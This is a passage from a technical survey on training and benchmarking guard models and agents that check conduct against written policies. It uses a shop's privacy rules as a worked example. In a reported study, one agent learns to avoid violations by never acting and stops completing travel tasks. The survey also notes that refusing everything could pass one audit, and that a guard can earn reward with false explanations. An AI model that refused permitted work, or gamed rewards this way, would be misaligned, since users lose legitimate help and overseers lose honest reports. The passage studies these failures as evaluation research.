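The supervised stage used 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from four existing safety datasets, whose harm categories the researchers rewrote as simple policies. Two-thirds of the examples train the model to produce only the label, using the second loss above. The rest also include a written line of reasoning, t, before the label:

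−E[log P(t, y | r, x)]

A reinforcement learning stage followed, using 11,000 examples and a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same input, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 score of 73.1% on the 543 test conversations, whose rules don't appear in the training set. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. The model DynaGuard was built from scored 60.7%, and Llama Guard 3, a guard model trained on fixed harm categories, scored 13.1%.

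Most of the improvement seems to have come from the supervised stage. In a separate comparison using a 4-billion-parameter model, training on DynaBench labels alone raised the score from 26.7% to 75.9%. Adding reasoning and the reinforcement stage left the score about the same, at 75.4%, but improved results on ordinary safety questions. Training on the safety datasets alone reached only 33.3%, which is good evidence that practice with varied policies matters.

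### What DynaBench teaches about norms

DynaBench contains prohibitions ("Do not give discounts"), conditional duties ("Call Sales if a customer has a budget over $90,000") and some ordering requirements, such as obtaining consent before adding to a database. Some rules also contain their own exceptions, such as one that forbids sharing trade secrets unless their owner has given permission.

The labelling could produce errors when a rule's exception is in a different rule. If GPT-4o judged the shop's R1 separately from the other rules, it would fail an assistant for reading a verified customer her address, as the flat-list reading did, and the guard would learn to do the same.

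Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of a sample of the labels in Hoover and colleagues' dataset. The rules came from a bank of separately written ones, so the dataset probably contains few conflicts between rules and gives the model little practice with rules that change each other. Even within single rules, the larger DynaGuard misjudged 60.7% of the test cases about rules with several clauses, compared with 1.4% of those about industry-specific rules.

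The labels also determine how the guard treats missing facts. In one worked example for the labeller, the rule is about enterprise customers and the conversation never reveals the user's customer type. The prescribed label is "not violated", with the highest ambiguity score, but the PASS or FAIL that the guard learns from doesn't include that score. If the shop's assistant read out a verified customer's orders and the log didn't record whether there was a fraud hold, a guard trained this way would probably pass the response without asking about the hold.

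### Changing the rule and keeping the case

In DynaBench, each generated conversation comes with its own policy. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, went further and trained on groups of nearly identical examples. Their guard reads a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of what an agent did, then writes a short analysis and lists the rules that the agent violated. The dataset has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the researchers varied them in three ways:

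- They changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy and kept the agent's actions the same.
- They kept the policy and changed a fact, such as whether someone had authorised the action or whether the agent refused to carry it out.
- They reordered the rules, gave them new labels, or added relevant rules that nobody had broken.

At the shop, deleting R2 would turn a lawful reading of an address into a breach, even though the conversation stayed the same. A guard that ignored the policy would give both versions the same verdict and so get one wrong. Renaming R1 as "K7" should change nothing in the verdict except the name in the list, so this test would expose a guard that had learned to associate "R1" with privacy.

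The table compares AdaGuard with DynaGuard and GPT-5.2 on both test sets. "Exact" is the share of cases in which a model listed all the violated rules and no others. DynaGuard gives only a verdict, so it has no "Exact" score.

| Model | AdaGuard's test, verdict | AdaGuard's test, exact | DynaBench, verdict | DynaBench, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 63.7% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
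| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | – | 80.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% | 83.1% | 82.9% |

Each guard does much better on the test that came with its own training data. Part of this gap may come from unfamiliar material, since DynaBench consists of conversations and AdaGuard's test mostly of agents using tools. But a model that had learned to follow any rule set should lose less when somebody else writes the rules. GPT-5.2's verdict scores on the two tests were 7 points apart, the smallest gap of the four models, but its exact scores were about 30 points apart, a much wider gap than either AdaGuard model's.

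AdaGuard's dataset is the only one described here that deliberately varies permissions and exceptions, so it comes closest to teaching how R2 and R3 work. Feng and colleagues don't describe any examples of deadlines or of duties that follow a violation. They also didn't train a version without the paired examples, so nobody knows how much those pairs contributed.

### What the reinforcement stage rewards

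A reward can score a verdict as right or wrong, or it can give partial credit. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b correctly classified a text under every supplied policy at once in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it started from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

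OpenAI's accounts don't describe the policies used in training, so outsiders can't check which kinds of norm they contain. The model's performance on *SafePyramid* collapsed once exceptions appeared, which suggests that its training included few of them. OpenAI did train it on one kind of priority, in which system messages prevail over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. This priority ranks sources, like *lex superior*, so it doesn't resolve a conflict between two rules in the same policy. On most tests of this ranking, the trained models did worse than the original models.

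AdaGuard's reward gives partial credit. An exact list earns 1 and a malformed answer earns −1. The right rules in the wrong order earn 0.8 + 0.15 S, and any other list earns

−0.5 + F + 0.25 S

where F measures the overlap between the two sets of rules and S measures how well their order agrees, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the shop's assistant has read an address to a stranger and missed the deadline for the notice, but has since suspended access. The correct list is R1 and R4.

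| The guard's list | Reward |
|---|---|
| R1, R4 | 1 |
| R4, R1 | 0.88 |
| R1 | 0.33 |
| R1, R5 | 0.13 |
| All nine rules | −0.05 |
| No violation | −0.5 |

These figures ignore a small penalty for long answers. A guard that finds the disclosure but misses the late notice gets part of the reward and can still earn more by finding both. The reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true, so a guard can earn the full reward with a bad explanation.

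The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 89.9% after the supervised stage to 89.3% after reinforcement, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 88.4% to 89.5%. Feng and colleagues note that a slightly different evaluation program produced the earlier scores. As with DynaGuard, the examples seem to matter more than the reinforcement.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Capital One, presents an unrelated guard with the same name. The paper is mainly about when a guard should spend time reasoning. Its model receives a user's message and a list of policies, and gives a separate verdict for each policy. It can answer immediately, reason about every policy, or choose which ones to reason about.

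To train the model to decide when to reason, Kazemi Rad and colleagues have it judge the same case again without reasoning. The reward is 1.5 if reasoning corrected a verdict that would otherwise have been wrong, and −1.25 if it made a correct one wrong. Unnecessary reasoning on an easy case earns 0.8, compared with 1 for reasoning on a hard case.

On policies from categories excluded from training, the model's F1 was 86.6% without reasoning and 88.2% with it, but reasoning raised the average time per answer from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. When the model could choose whether to reason, it also scored 88.2%, averaging 7.5 seconds. An ordinary Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters scored 88.8% in 3.9 seconds, so this test is not strong evidence for the special training. The policies describe kinds of harm derived from existing safety datasets, and the model judges each one separately, so no policy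 has to waive another.

### Adding rules to a trained model

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate policies changing after training. They extracted rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI in 13 language settings and trained a guard model, BabelGuard, on requests that follow or break them. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter version on all but a random tenth of the rules. They then trained it on examples of the held-out rules, mixed with about five old examples for each rule it already knew, so that it would not forget those earlier rules.

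The table gives F1 scores for the rules that Zhao and colleagues held back. The disguised requests hide a violation in official-sounding language.

| Test cases | Before the update, rule not shown | Before the update, rule shown | After the update, rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Disguised requests | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

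Showing the model an unfamiliar rule clearly improved its performance, so it used the rule to some extent. Training on examples of that rule then improved performance by about as much again. A company that adds a rule on Monday and can't retrain until Friday would get the performance in the middle column until then.

After the update, BabelGuard did equally well on old and new rules. This doesn't establish that the replayed examples prevented forgetting, because the researchers didn't test an update without them. The update only added rules. Repealing or reversing one would be a harder test, because the model would have to disregard something it had learned. On the full test set, the finished model scored 0.95 on simple requests without seeing any rule and 0.97 with the rule, so it may well keep applying a repealed rule.

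BabelSafe loses most norm structures when it extracts rules. The extraction prompt covers only prohibited actions, and a second prompt splits complex rules into the smallest possible parts. An exception written as a permission has no obvious place in that format. The Italian rules include a category on reporting incidents and corrective measures, which probably contains duties that follow a violation, but splitting can easily separate such a duty from the rule whose violation triggers it.

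### Training an agent that acts

While the guards above judge conduct, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trains an agent to act, using a program compiled from a written policy to determine which of its actions are allowed. Companies already use such programs to block forbidden actions. Yu proposes saving the program's verdicts and training the agent on them.

The agent attempts each task several times in an environment where some of the documents it reads contain malicious instructions. Yu uses successful attempts with no forbidden action as good examples and attempts with a forbidden action as bad ones, cutting each bad example off at the end of the turn containing that action. Yu then trains the agent to prefer the good example to the bad one for the same task.

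On new tasks, the share of attempts containing a forbidden action fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the bad examples were failures that broke no rule, the share fell only to 31.9%, so most of the benefit came from the program's verdicts. On a group of tasks whose policy was not used in training, the share fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. This is encouraging, but the policies all use the same small set of conditions, such as whether the user named the recipient of a payment. An agent could improve on all of them by becoming warier of instructions it finds in documents, without getting any better at reading rules.

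Yu finds that an agent learns most from the verdicts when the same kind of action is sometimes permitted and sometimes forbidden. Otherwise it can avoid violations by never taking the action. Something similar may have happened with the travel tasks, where the agent completed 64.3% of those that required a change, such as a new booking, before training and none afterwards.

This method can't teach R4. The good examples contain no violation, so they never include a repair, and the bad examples stop at the violation. An assistant that disclosed an address and then told the privacy officer would produce the same bad example as one that told nobody.

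### What pass or fail cannot teach

A pass/fail label has a similar limitation because it can't separate the three situations that a guard for the shop has to tell apart: R2 waived R1, someone broke R1 and compensated for it, or someone broke R1 and didn't compensate for it.

The table compares two ways of assigning pass or fail with a list of violated rules and with a fuller label. It uses the worked trace's assumptions that a late notice is still due and that R5 allows four hours to suspend access.

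| Case | Any violation fails | Compensated violations pass | Violated rules | Fuller label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified customer with no fraud hold hears her own address | Pass | Pass | None | R2 waived R1 |
| A stranger asks for it and is refused | Pass | Pass | None | R1 applied and the assistant obeyed it |
| A stranger hears it, and the notice goes out within an hour | Fail | Pass | R1 | R1 violated and compensated |
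| A stranger hears it, and after an hour there is no notice | Fail | Fail | R1 | R1 violated; notice due within 23 hours |
| A stranger hears it, and after two days nobody has done anything | Fail | Fail | R1, R4, R5 | All three violated; notice and suspension overdue |

If any violation counts as a fail, the last three cases get the same label, so training doesn't reward a guard for detecting whether the notice was sent. If compensated violations count as a pass, the first three cases get the same label, and training doesn't reward the guard for distinguishing a lawful disclosure from a reported breach.

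The reinforcement stage has the same problem. Suppose a guard model writes eight answers about the last case, and all eight say FAIL but only four mention the missing notice. If the reward depends only on the verdict, every answer earns the same score, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the difference between them.

A list of violated rules is better because it separates the last case from the two before it. It still can't distinguish a notice that has been sent from one that is unsent but not yet late. It also doesn't show whether R1 is missing from the list because R2 waived it or because nobody disclosed anything. This difference matters if the shop repeals R2, since the verdict then changes in the first case but not in the second.

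DynaGuard, AdaGuard and BabelGuard all train on written explanations, and a good one would mention R2. This may help make up for the coarse label, but only if the explanation is right, and the label gives no way to check that. GPT-5 wrote BabelGuard's explanations after being told the verdict and instructed to treat it as correct. A coarse label also doesn't teach the difference between an exception and a repair, though a capable model may already know it from earlier training and can still use that knowledge.

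### A fuller label

What follows is a proposal, and nobody appears to have trained a rule-following model this way. For each rule, the label would record:

- whether the rule applied, and if not, whether another rule waived it or its condition never arose
- whether the agent has complied, still has time to comply, or has violated the rule
- whether a later act compensated for a violation
- what is still owed, by whom and by when
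- which missing fact, if any, leaves the answer undecided

Having people write such labels for thousands of traces would be expensive, and a model that judges each rule separately would get many of the labels wrong. A compliance checker could produce the labels instead. The researchers would first write the rules in a formal language, generate traces, and have the checker record each rule's status after every step. A language model would then turn the rules and traces into ordinary English. The main risk is that a small change in wording at this last step can change what a rule requires, while the label would still describe the original rule.

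The paired examples from AdaGuard would suit training on rule sets supplied in context. Removing the notice from a trace changes R1 from compensated to uncompensated but leaves the violation in place. Removing R2 from the policy changes R1 from waived to violated. If a guard changes the correct part of its answer and nothing else, it is probably applying the rules correctly.

Yu's method could be extended to agents that act by adding examples that start just after a violation. The good continuation sends the notice, and the bad one carries on as if nothing had happened. The violation would still have to lower the agent's score. If sending the notice restored the full score, training could teach the agent to break the rule and then repair the violation, as with the penalties in the previous section.

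Fuller labels might not be worth the trouble. A small model has to learn more from the same number of examples, and every extra field is another place for an error. One way to test this is to train two copies of a guard on the same traces, one with pass-or-fail labels and one with full labels, and compare their pass-or-fail verdicts on policies that neither has seen. If the second did no better, the extra detail would not have improved the guard's judgment, though it would still be useful to a manager reading the guard's reports.

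## Designing test sets that cover the norm structures

Designers can build a test set around norm structures by treating each structure as a factor with a few possible values and choosing cases by how they combine those values. Most test sets are instead built by topic. A designer picks a few industries, writes policies for each, and then writes cases for the policies. The resulting set can contain a thousand refund requests but no case in which a fraud hold overrides an exception.

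### Six factors

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Norm type | obligation; prohibition; permission |
| Exception | absent; present but not triggered; triggered; triggered but itself overridden |
| Violation state | none; first duty broken; compensation missed as well |
| Time type | punctual; maintenance; achievement that lapses at its deadline; achievement that stays due afterwards |
| Conflict | none; settled because one rule is more specific; settled by a stated priority; unsettled |
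| Wording | familiar; against common sense; invented |

The case in which the shop's assistant read out the order list during a fraud hold is one combination. It has a prohibition, an exception that is itself overridden, a broken first duty, a maintenance time type, no conflict and familiar wording.

The full design has 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,728 cells. A single case per cell is weak evidence of how a model handles that cell, because the model can get it right by luck. Twenty cases per cell would make 34,560, far more than people could review.

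Some cells are impossible or redundant. Nobody can violate a permission, which rules out 384 cells and leaves 1,344. Time types describe duties, so a permission doesn't have one, and merging the permission cells that differ only in time type leaves 1,200. A prohibition can't be an achievement, because obeying a ban once before a deadline doesn't fulfill it. Removing those cells leaves 912.

A triggered exception and a broken duty can also occur in the same case, because the duty can be broken before the exception applies. In the worked trace, the caller passed the identity check only after the disclosure, so the exception applied from then on and the breach still stood. A designer who overlooks this timing might delete every cell with that combination.

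### Covering arrays

Software testers face the same explosion of combinations with programs that have many settings. They use covering arrays, which are sets of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* factors appears at least once. An array with *t* = 2 covers all pairs, and one with *t* = 3 covers all triples. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings but need only six tests to cover every pair.

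The method relies on most faults involving few factors. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single value triggered 67% of the failures in one NASA application, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in the applications they studied required a combination of more than six values. These were ordinary programs, though, and language models may not fail in the same way.

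For the six factors here, covering all pairs takes at least 16 cases, because exception and time type have four values each and a single case covers only one of their 16 pairs. Covering all triples takes at least 64 cases, because exception, time type and conflict have 4 × 4 × 4 combinations. The smallest possible array may be somewhat larger than these minimums.

Pairs alone would be a poor choice for norms, as three facts from the shop show. These four cases cover every pair of values:

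| Identity check | Fraud hold | The customer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | No | Her address |
| Failed | Yes | Her past orders |
| Passed | No | Her past orders |
| Passed | Yes | Her address |

The four cases omit a customer who passes the check while her account is under a hold and asks for her past orders. A flat list of rules got this session wrong. A model that applied the hold to addresses but not to orders would pass all four cases. Exceptions change what other rules do, so testing triples seems the sensible minimum.

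Deleting test cases that contain impossible combinations can also delete the only case that covers some other pair. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, removing the tests that run Internet Explorer on an unsupported system also removes the only test of Linux with a particular network protocol. NIST's free tool, ACTS, avoids this by letting the designer state the constraints before it builds the array. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, but a test designer can accept a few extra cases.

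Removing cells can raise the minimum number of test cases. If permissions have no time type, a permission case can't cover any of the 16 pairs of exception and time type. Permissions still have to appear with each of the four exception values, so covering all pairs takes at least 20 cases. For triples, the minimum rises from 64 to 80.

The guarantee also depends on how the designer divides up the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If the designer merged exception and conflict into one factor with 16 values, covering all pairs would take at least 64 cases instead of 16. *M³-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by its coverage of inputs. That seems right here too, because a case can contain an exception that no plausible model would misread.

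Norms that involve time need two more kinds of test. The first checks behavior just before, at and just after a time boundary. For R4, that means a notice sent after 23 hours 59 minutes, after exactly 24 hours, and after 24 hours 1 minute. The second varies the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues describe arrays of event sequences in which any few events appear in every possible order, though not necessarily next to each other. A sequence and its reverse cover both orders of every pair. For five events, such as an identity check, a fraud hold, a disclosure, a notice and a suspension, eight of the 120 possible sequences cover every order of any three.

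### One full group of cases

Cases in a covering array usually differ in several factors at once, so a wrong answer doesn't immediately show which factor caused it. Groups of cases that differ in a single fact make the cause easier to identify. In the group below, the assistant receives a request for the address on Ana's account at 09:00 on Monday. The log ends at 10:00 on Tuesday unless the row gives another time. As in the worked trace, a late notice is still due, and R5 allows four hours for the suspension.

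| Case | Facts | Rules broken | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana has passed the identity check, there is no hold, and the assistant reads out her address | None; R2 lifts R1 | Nothing |
| 2 | As 1, but the caller failed the check | R1, R4 | Notice, overdue; suspension by 13:00 |
| 3 | As 1, but the account is under a fraud hold | R1, R4 | Notice, overdue; suspension by 13:00 |
| 4 | As 3, but the assistant declines to read it out | None | Nothing |
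| 5 | As 3, but the log ends on Monday at 12:00 | R1 | Notice by Tuesday 09:00 |
| 6 | As 3, but the assistant notifies the privacy officer on Monday at 15:00 | R1, compensated | Nothing |
| 7 | As 1, but the assistant notifies the privacy officer on Monday at 15:00 | None; the notice was unnecessary | Nothing |
| 8 | As 3, but the security team suspends access on Tuesday at 09:30 | R1 and R4, compensated | Notice, overdue |
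| 9 | As 3, but the log ends on Tuesday at 14:00 | R1, R4, R5 | Notice and suspension, both overdue |

Cases 6 and 7 contain the same actions in the same order and differ only in the hold, which determines whether the disclosure was a breach that the notice repaired or was lawful and needed no notice. A model that treats a repair as permission will miss the breach in case 6. A model that treats every disclosure as requiring a notice will get case 1 wrong.

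The scoring should give credit for a pair only when the guard gets both members right. A guard that flags every disclosure as a breach gets seven of the nine verdicts right if the question is only pass or fail. Under paired scoring, it gets no credit for 1 and 3 or for 6 and 7, and those failures show which rules it ignores.

An average over separate cases can hide even cruder behaviour. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) has models check 225 requests against nine prohibitions, and each noncompliant request breaks exactly one. The best model got 55.1% right. Gemma 3 1B reached 53.3% with one method by calling nearly every request compliant, which is true of about 53% of them. It correctly named the broken prohibition in two cases.

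### Changes that should leave the answer alone

Some tests don't need an expected answer. They can check that the verdict stays the same after one of AdaGuard's harmless edits, such as reordering the rules or adding one that nobody has broken. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations and ran 36 of them on three language models, in 561,297 groups of tests.

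*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether models that judge content under a policy change their verdicts when the policy is edited but its meaning stays the same. One edit moved the exceptions from their clauses into a section at the front. DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts then changed 9.1 percentage points more often than between identical runs. Across three edits that preserve meaning, Gemini Flash's verdicts changed an average of 7.6 points more often than between identical runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol's changed no more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict in 6.3% of cases even when nothing had been edited, so these tests need repeated runs as a baseline.

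False alarms are the main difficulty. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that an edit meant to be harmless can accidentally change the meaning. For example, R2 in the shop's rules contains "you may disclose it", where "it" is the personal data in R1, and R5 refers to "that notice". If the rules were shuffled, those words could point to the wrong thing or to nothing. Before shuffling, the designer has to replace them with full descriptions and check that the policy doesn't give later rules priority.

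A model can pass every test of this kind by giving the same wrong answer each time. The test set therefore also needs cases with changes that should alter the correct answer.

### Altered rules that a good test set should detect

Programmers check their tests by deliberately adding faults to a program and seeing whether any test fails. The same method can check the tests for a rule set. The designer alters one rule to match a possible misreading of it, recomputes the expected answers, and counts how many change. If none do, the test set can't distinguish a model that misreads the rule that way from one that reads it correctly.

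Deleting R3 changes the answers to cases 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Extending R4's deadline to 48 hours changes the answers to cases 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. So these cases would detect a model that ignored the hold or misread the deadline.

The nine cases would miss another common mistake, which is treating R2 as if it said "you must disclose" instead of "you may". None of the nine answers would change, because the assistant reads out the address in every case where R2 applies. The group needs a tenth case, in which Ana has passed the check, there is no hold, and the assistant declines to give her the address. Declining breaks no rule when R2 says "may", but it would break R2 if the rule said "must".

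### Computing the expected answers

Kuhn and colleagues observe that a thousand generated inputs are of little use if the tester can't determine what the outputs should be. A compliance checker can supply the correct answers for tests of norms, just as it could label training data. It can also recompute all the answers when the designer changes a rule, which would be tedious and error-prone by hand.

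Where logics disagree about the right answer, a designer can compute it under several of them and keep only the cases where they agree. After an improper disclosure, the ranking of worlds, the constrained version of input/output logic and the compensation chain all make the notice obligatory, so a question about the notice can stay in the test set. But the designer has to choose which logics to include. Standard deontic logic can't represent duties that follow a violation, so including it would remove every case that involves a repair.

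Keeping only agreed cases would also remove the 228 of the 912 possible cells that contain an unsettled conflict, because sceptical and credulous reasoning differ there by definition. For these, the designer can state the semantics in the prompt, for example "If two rules conflict and neither has priority, do nothing and refer the request to a manager." This makes the expected answer clear, but the case then also tests whether the model follows that instruction. Ozeki and colleagues found that telling models how to read a rule worked unevenly. If the designer neither drops these cases nor states the semantics, the score partly measures how well a model guesses the designer's preferences, as in the airline tasks whose answer key was based on one reading of an ambiguous policy.

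### Separate scores for judging and acting

Each case can appear in two forms. To test judging, the designer gives the model the finished log and asks which rules the assistant broke and which obligations it still has to meet. To test acting, the designer stops the log just before a decision and lets the model continue.

The acting version often has several correct answers. If Ana has passed the check and there is no hold, the assistant may read out her address or decline, because R2 only permits disclosure. After a breach on Monday morning, it can send the notice at once or an hour before the deadline, so the run has to continue until the deadline has passed. Testing R4 also requires starting some runs with a breach already in the log, since a careful model may never break R1 and so never have a duty to report.

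Combining the two scores would hide cases where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly. Such a model knows the rule but doesn't apply it, so explaining the rule again is unlikely to help. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) found gaps of roughly this kind by comparing models' behaviour with the safety rules those models had stated. Consistency scores ranged from 0.25 for Llama to 0.80 for o4-mini on the categories where all four models had stated a clear rule.

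### MANTRA

If a language model writes the formal rules, somebody has to check that they match the text. *MANTRA*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, does this by having a model formalise the same passage twice in different ways and using a solver to look for disagreements. It starts from a written manual and a list of the software tools available to the agent:

1. A program divides the manual into passages, and a model marks which ones refer to each other. The program then picks a few passages, favouring those it has used least.
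2. The model writes a scenario, with a user's request and the relevant facts.
3. The model writes checks for the agent's trace. A check can require a tool call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another.
4. Separately, the model writes a "world model", which lists what must be true before each tool call and what each call changes.
5. The solver Z3 searches for a trace of up to 16 steps that passes every check but breaks a precondition in the world model. If it finds one, the model decides which of the two is wrong and repairs it.
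6. The solver then searches for a trace that the world model allows but that fails a single check, which may mean that the check is too strict.

One scenario asks an agent to supply a monitor that is in stock. The first version of the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify which came first. The solver produced a trace that assigned the worker first. The world model ruled this out, so the pipeline added a requirement that the lookup come first.

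The researchers used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 scenarios in six domains: company operations, airline cabin safety, a doctor's job in a video game, and the three customer service domains of τ²-bench. The longest manual has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools. After up to five rounds of repair and a manual review that removed 12 cases, 285 tasks remained. The researchers found no case in which both formalisations contained the same error. However, they discarded scenarios that were still in dispute instead of resolving them, so the final set probably under-represents the passages that are hardest to formalise.

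They then ran six fairly small models on every task five times. Qwen3.6 36B did best overall. When Gemma 4 8B's published scores are weighted by the number of tasks, it passed all the checks in about 48% of attempts and succeeded in all five attempts on about 35% of tasks. Results for single domains are less reliable because some labels appear to have been switched. The percentages printed for cabin safety fit a set of 63 tasks, but the paper lists 43 tasks for that domain and 63 for operations.

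Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% failed because the agent never made a required call. Another 18% failed an ordering rule because one of the two calls was missing, and 20% failed because the agent made a forbidden call. Only 2% failed because calls were in the wrong order. Most of the skipped calls were look-ups. For example, when asked to swap an item in an order, Qwen3.6 looked up the customer, the order and both items, and correctly changed nothing. In all five of its attempts, Gemma 4 looked up only the order and then modified it.

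This seems to contradict Elkoussy and Perez, whose agents made nearly all the required calls but often in the wrong order. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, because Elkoussy and Perez's procedures told the agent which tools to call, while in *MANTRA* the agent has to work out from a manual that a look-up is necessary. The failure categories also contribute, because a skipped call counts as missing and can't also count as out of order.

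Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one medical case, the user asks only for a diagnosis, but the manual requires the doctor to deliver suitable food after the tests. The answer key follows the request, though a test of rule-following might reasonably require the answer to follow the manual.

The manual's definitions also caused problems. One passage says that a diabetic patient needs insulin or food high in glucose, such as cookies. Another, a constitutive rule much like R6, lists which foods are high in glucose. The pipeline left this rule out of the sample, so the check accepted only cookies until the researchers corrected it by hand.

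Two limits matter for rule sets like the shop's. First, the checks apply to tool calls, so they can't cover what an agent says. Under the cabin safety manual, passengers should not learn of a bomb threat, but forbidding every announcement would be too broad and forbidding an exact sentence would be useless. R1 has the same problem. Second, a trace that breaks a precondition counts as non-compliant whatever follows, so the world model has no natural way to represent a duty like R4.

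*MANTRA* measures coverage by passage rather than by norm structure, so a set of tasks can touch every page of a manual without including a case where an exception applies. The two approaches would combine well, with the factors determining which kinds of case to generate and the manual supplying the content.

### An audit of existing tests

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried to measure the quality of tests for customer service agents. They had language models score each test set in four ways:

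- whether the expected behaviour fits the user's request
- whether it complies with the policy
- how many policy items the user's request breaks, on average
- what share of the policy's items at least three tasks challenge

To check whether the scores measure test-set quality, the researchers damaged test sets on purpose. The first score fell steadily as they swapped the expected behaviours of 20% to 80% of the tasks. The other three scores fell when they swapped the airline and retail policies. The scores also mostly gave the expected ranking for test sets written by models of different strengths. Agreement with human ratings was moderate to strong, but only one person rated the tasks, and they rated 50.

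The expected behaviour in the low-scoring generated tasks had five recurring faults: invented steps, omitted information that the agent had to collect, skipped confirmations that were required, incorrect handling of compensation, and actions that the policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy would lose marks on such tasks.

The audit also covered the 50 human-written airline tasks of τ³-bench. According to one judge model, 31% of the policy's items were each challenged by at least three tasks, and according to the other, 46% were. Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the items is not challenged by any task, but their measure doesn't quite support that, since it also counts items challenged by only one or two tasks as uncovered. The tasks also scored low on consistency, but mainly because they specify only the final outcome, which the scoring treats as leaving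 out required steps.

The coverage score counts only requests that conflict with the policy. Koren and colleagues chose this because nearly every task touches most of the policy, so counting relevant items would give almost any test set a perfect score. But a test set made up entirely of forbidden requests could also score perfectly, and an agent that refused every request would pass it. Cases 1 and 7 from the shop would add nothing to the score, although they are the ones that would expose an overcautious model.

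### What the main test sets cover

The table below compares several test sets by the norm structures their published descriptions mention. The entries are judgements about design rather than counts of cases. A dash means there is no sign of cases built around that structure.

| Test set | Permissions | Exceptions | Duties after a breach | Time | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozeki and colleagues (2025) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
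| *SafePyramid* | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| *DeonticBench* | Few | Some | Few | – | – |
| DynaBench | – | Within a single rule | – | Order of steps | – |
| AdaGuard's test set | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| τ²-bench | Yes | Some | – | In the policy, but not in the score | By accident |
| *MANTRA* | – | As conditions on tool calls | – | Order of calls | – |
| Cisneros-Velarde | – | – | – | – | – |
| *PM-Bench* | – | – | – | Yes | – |
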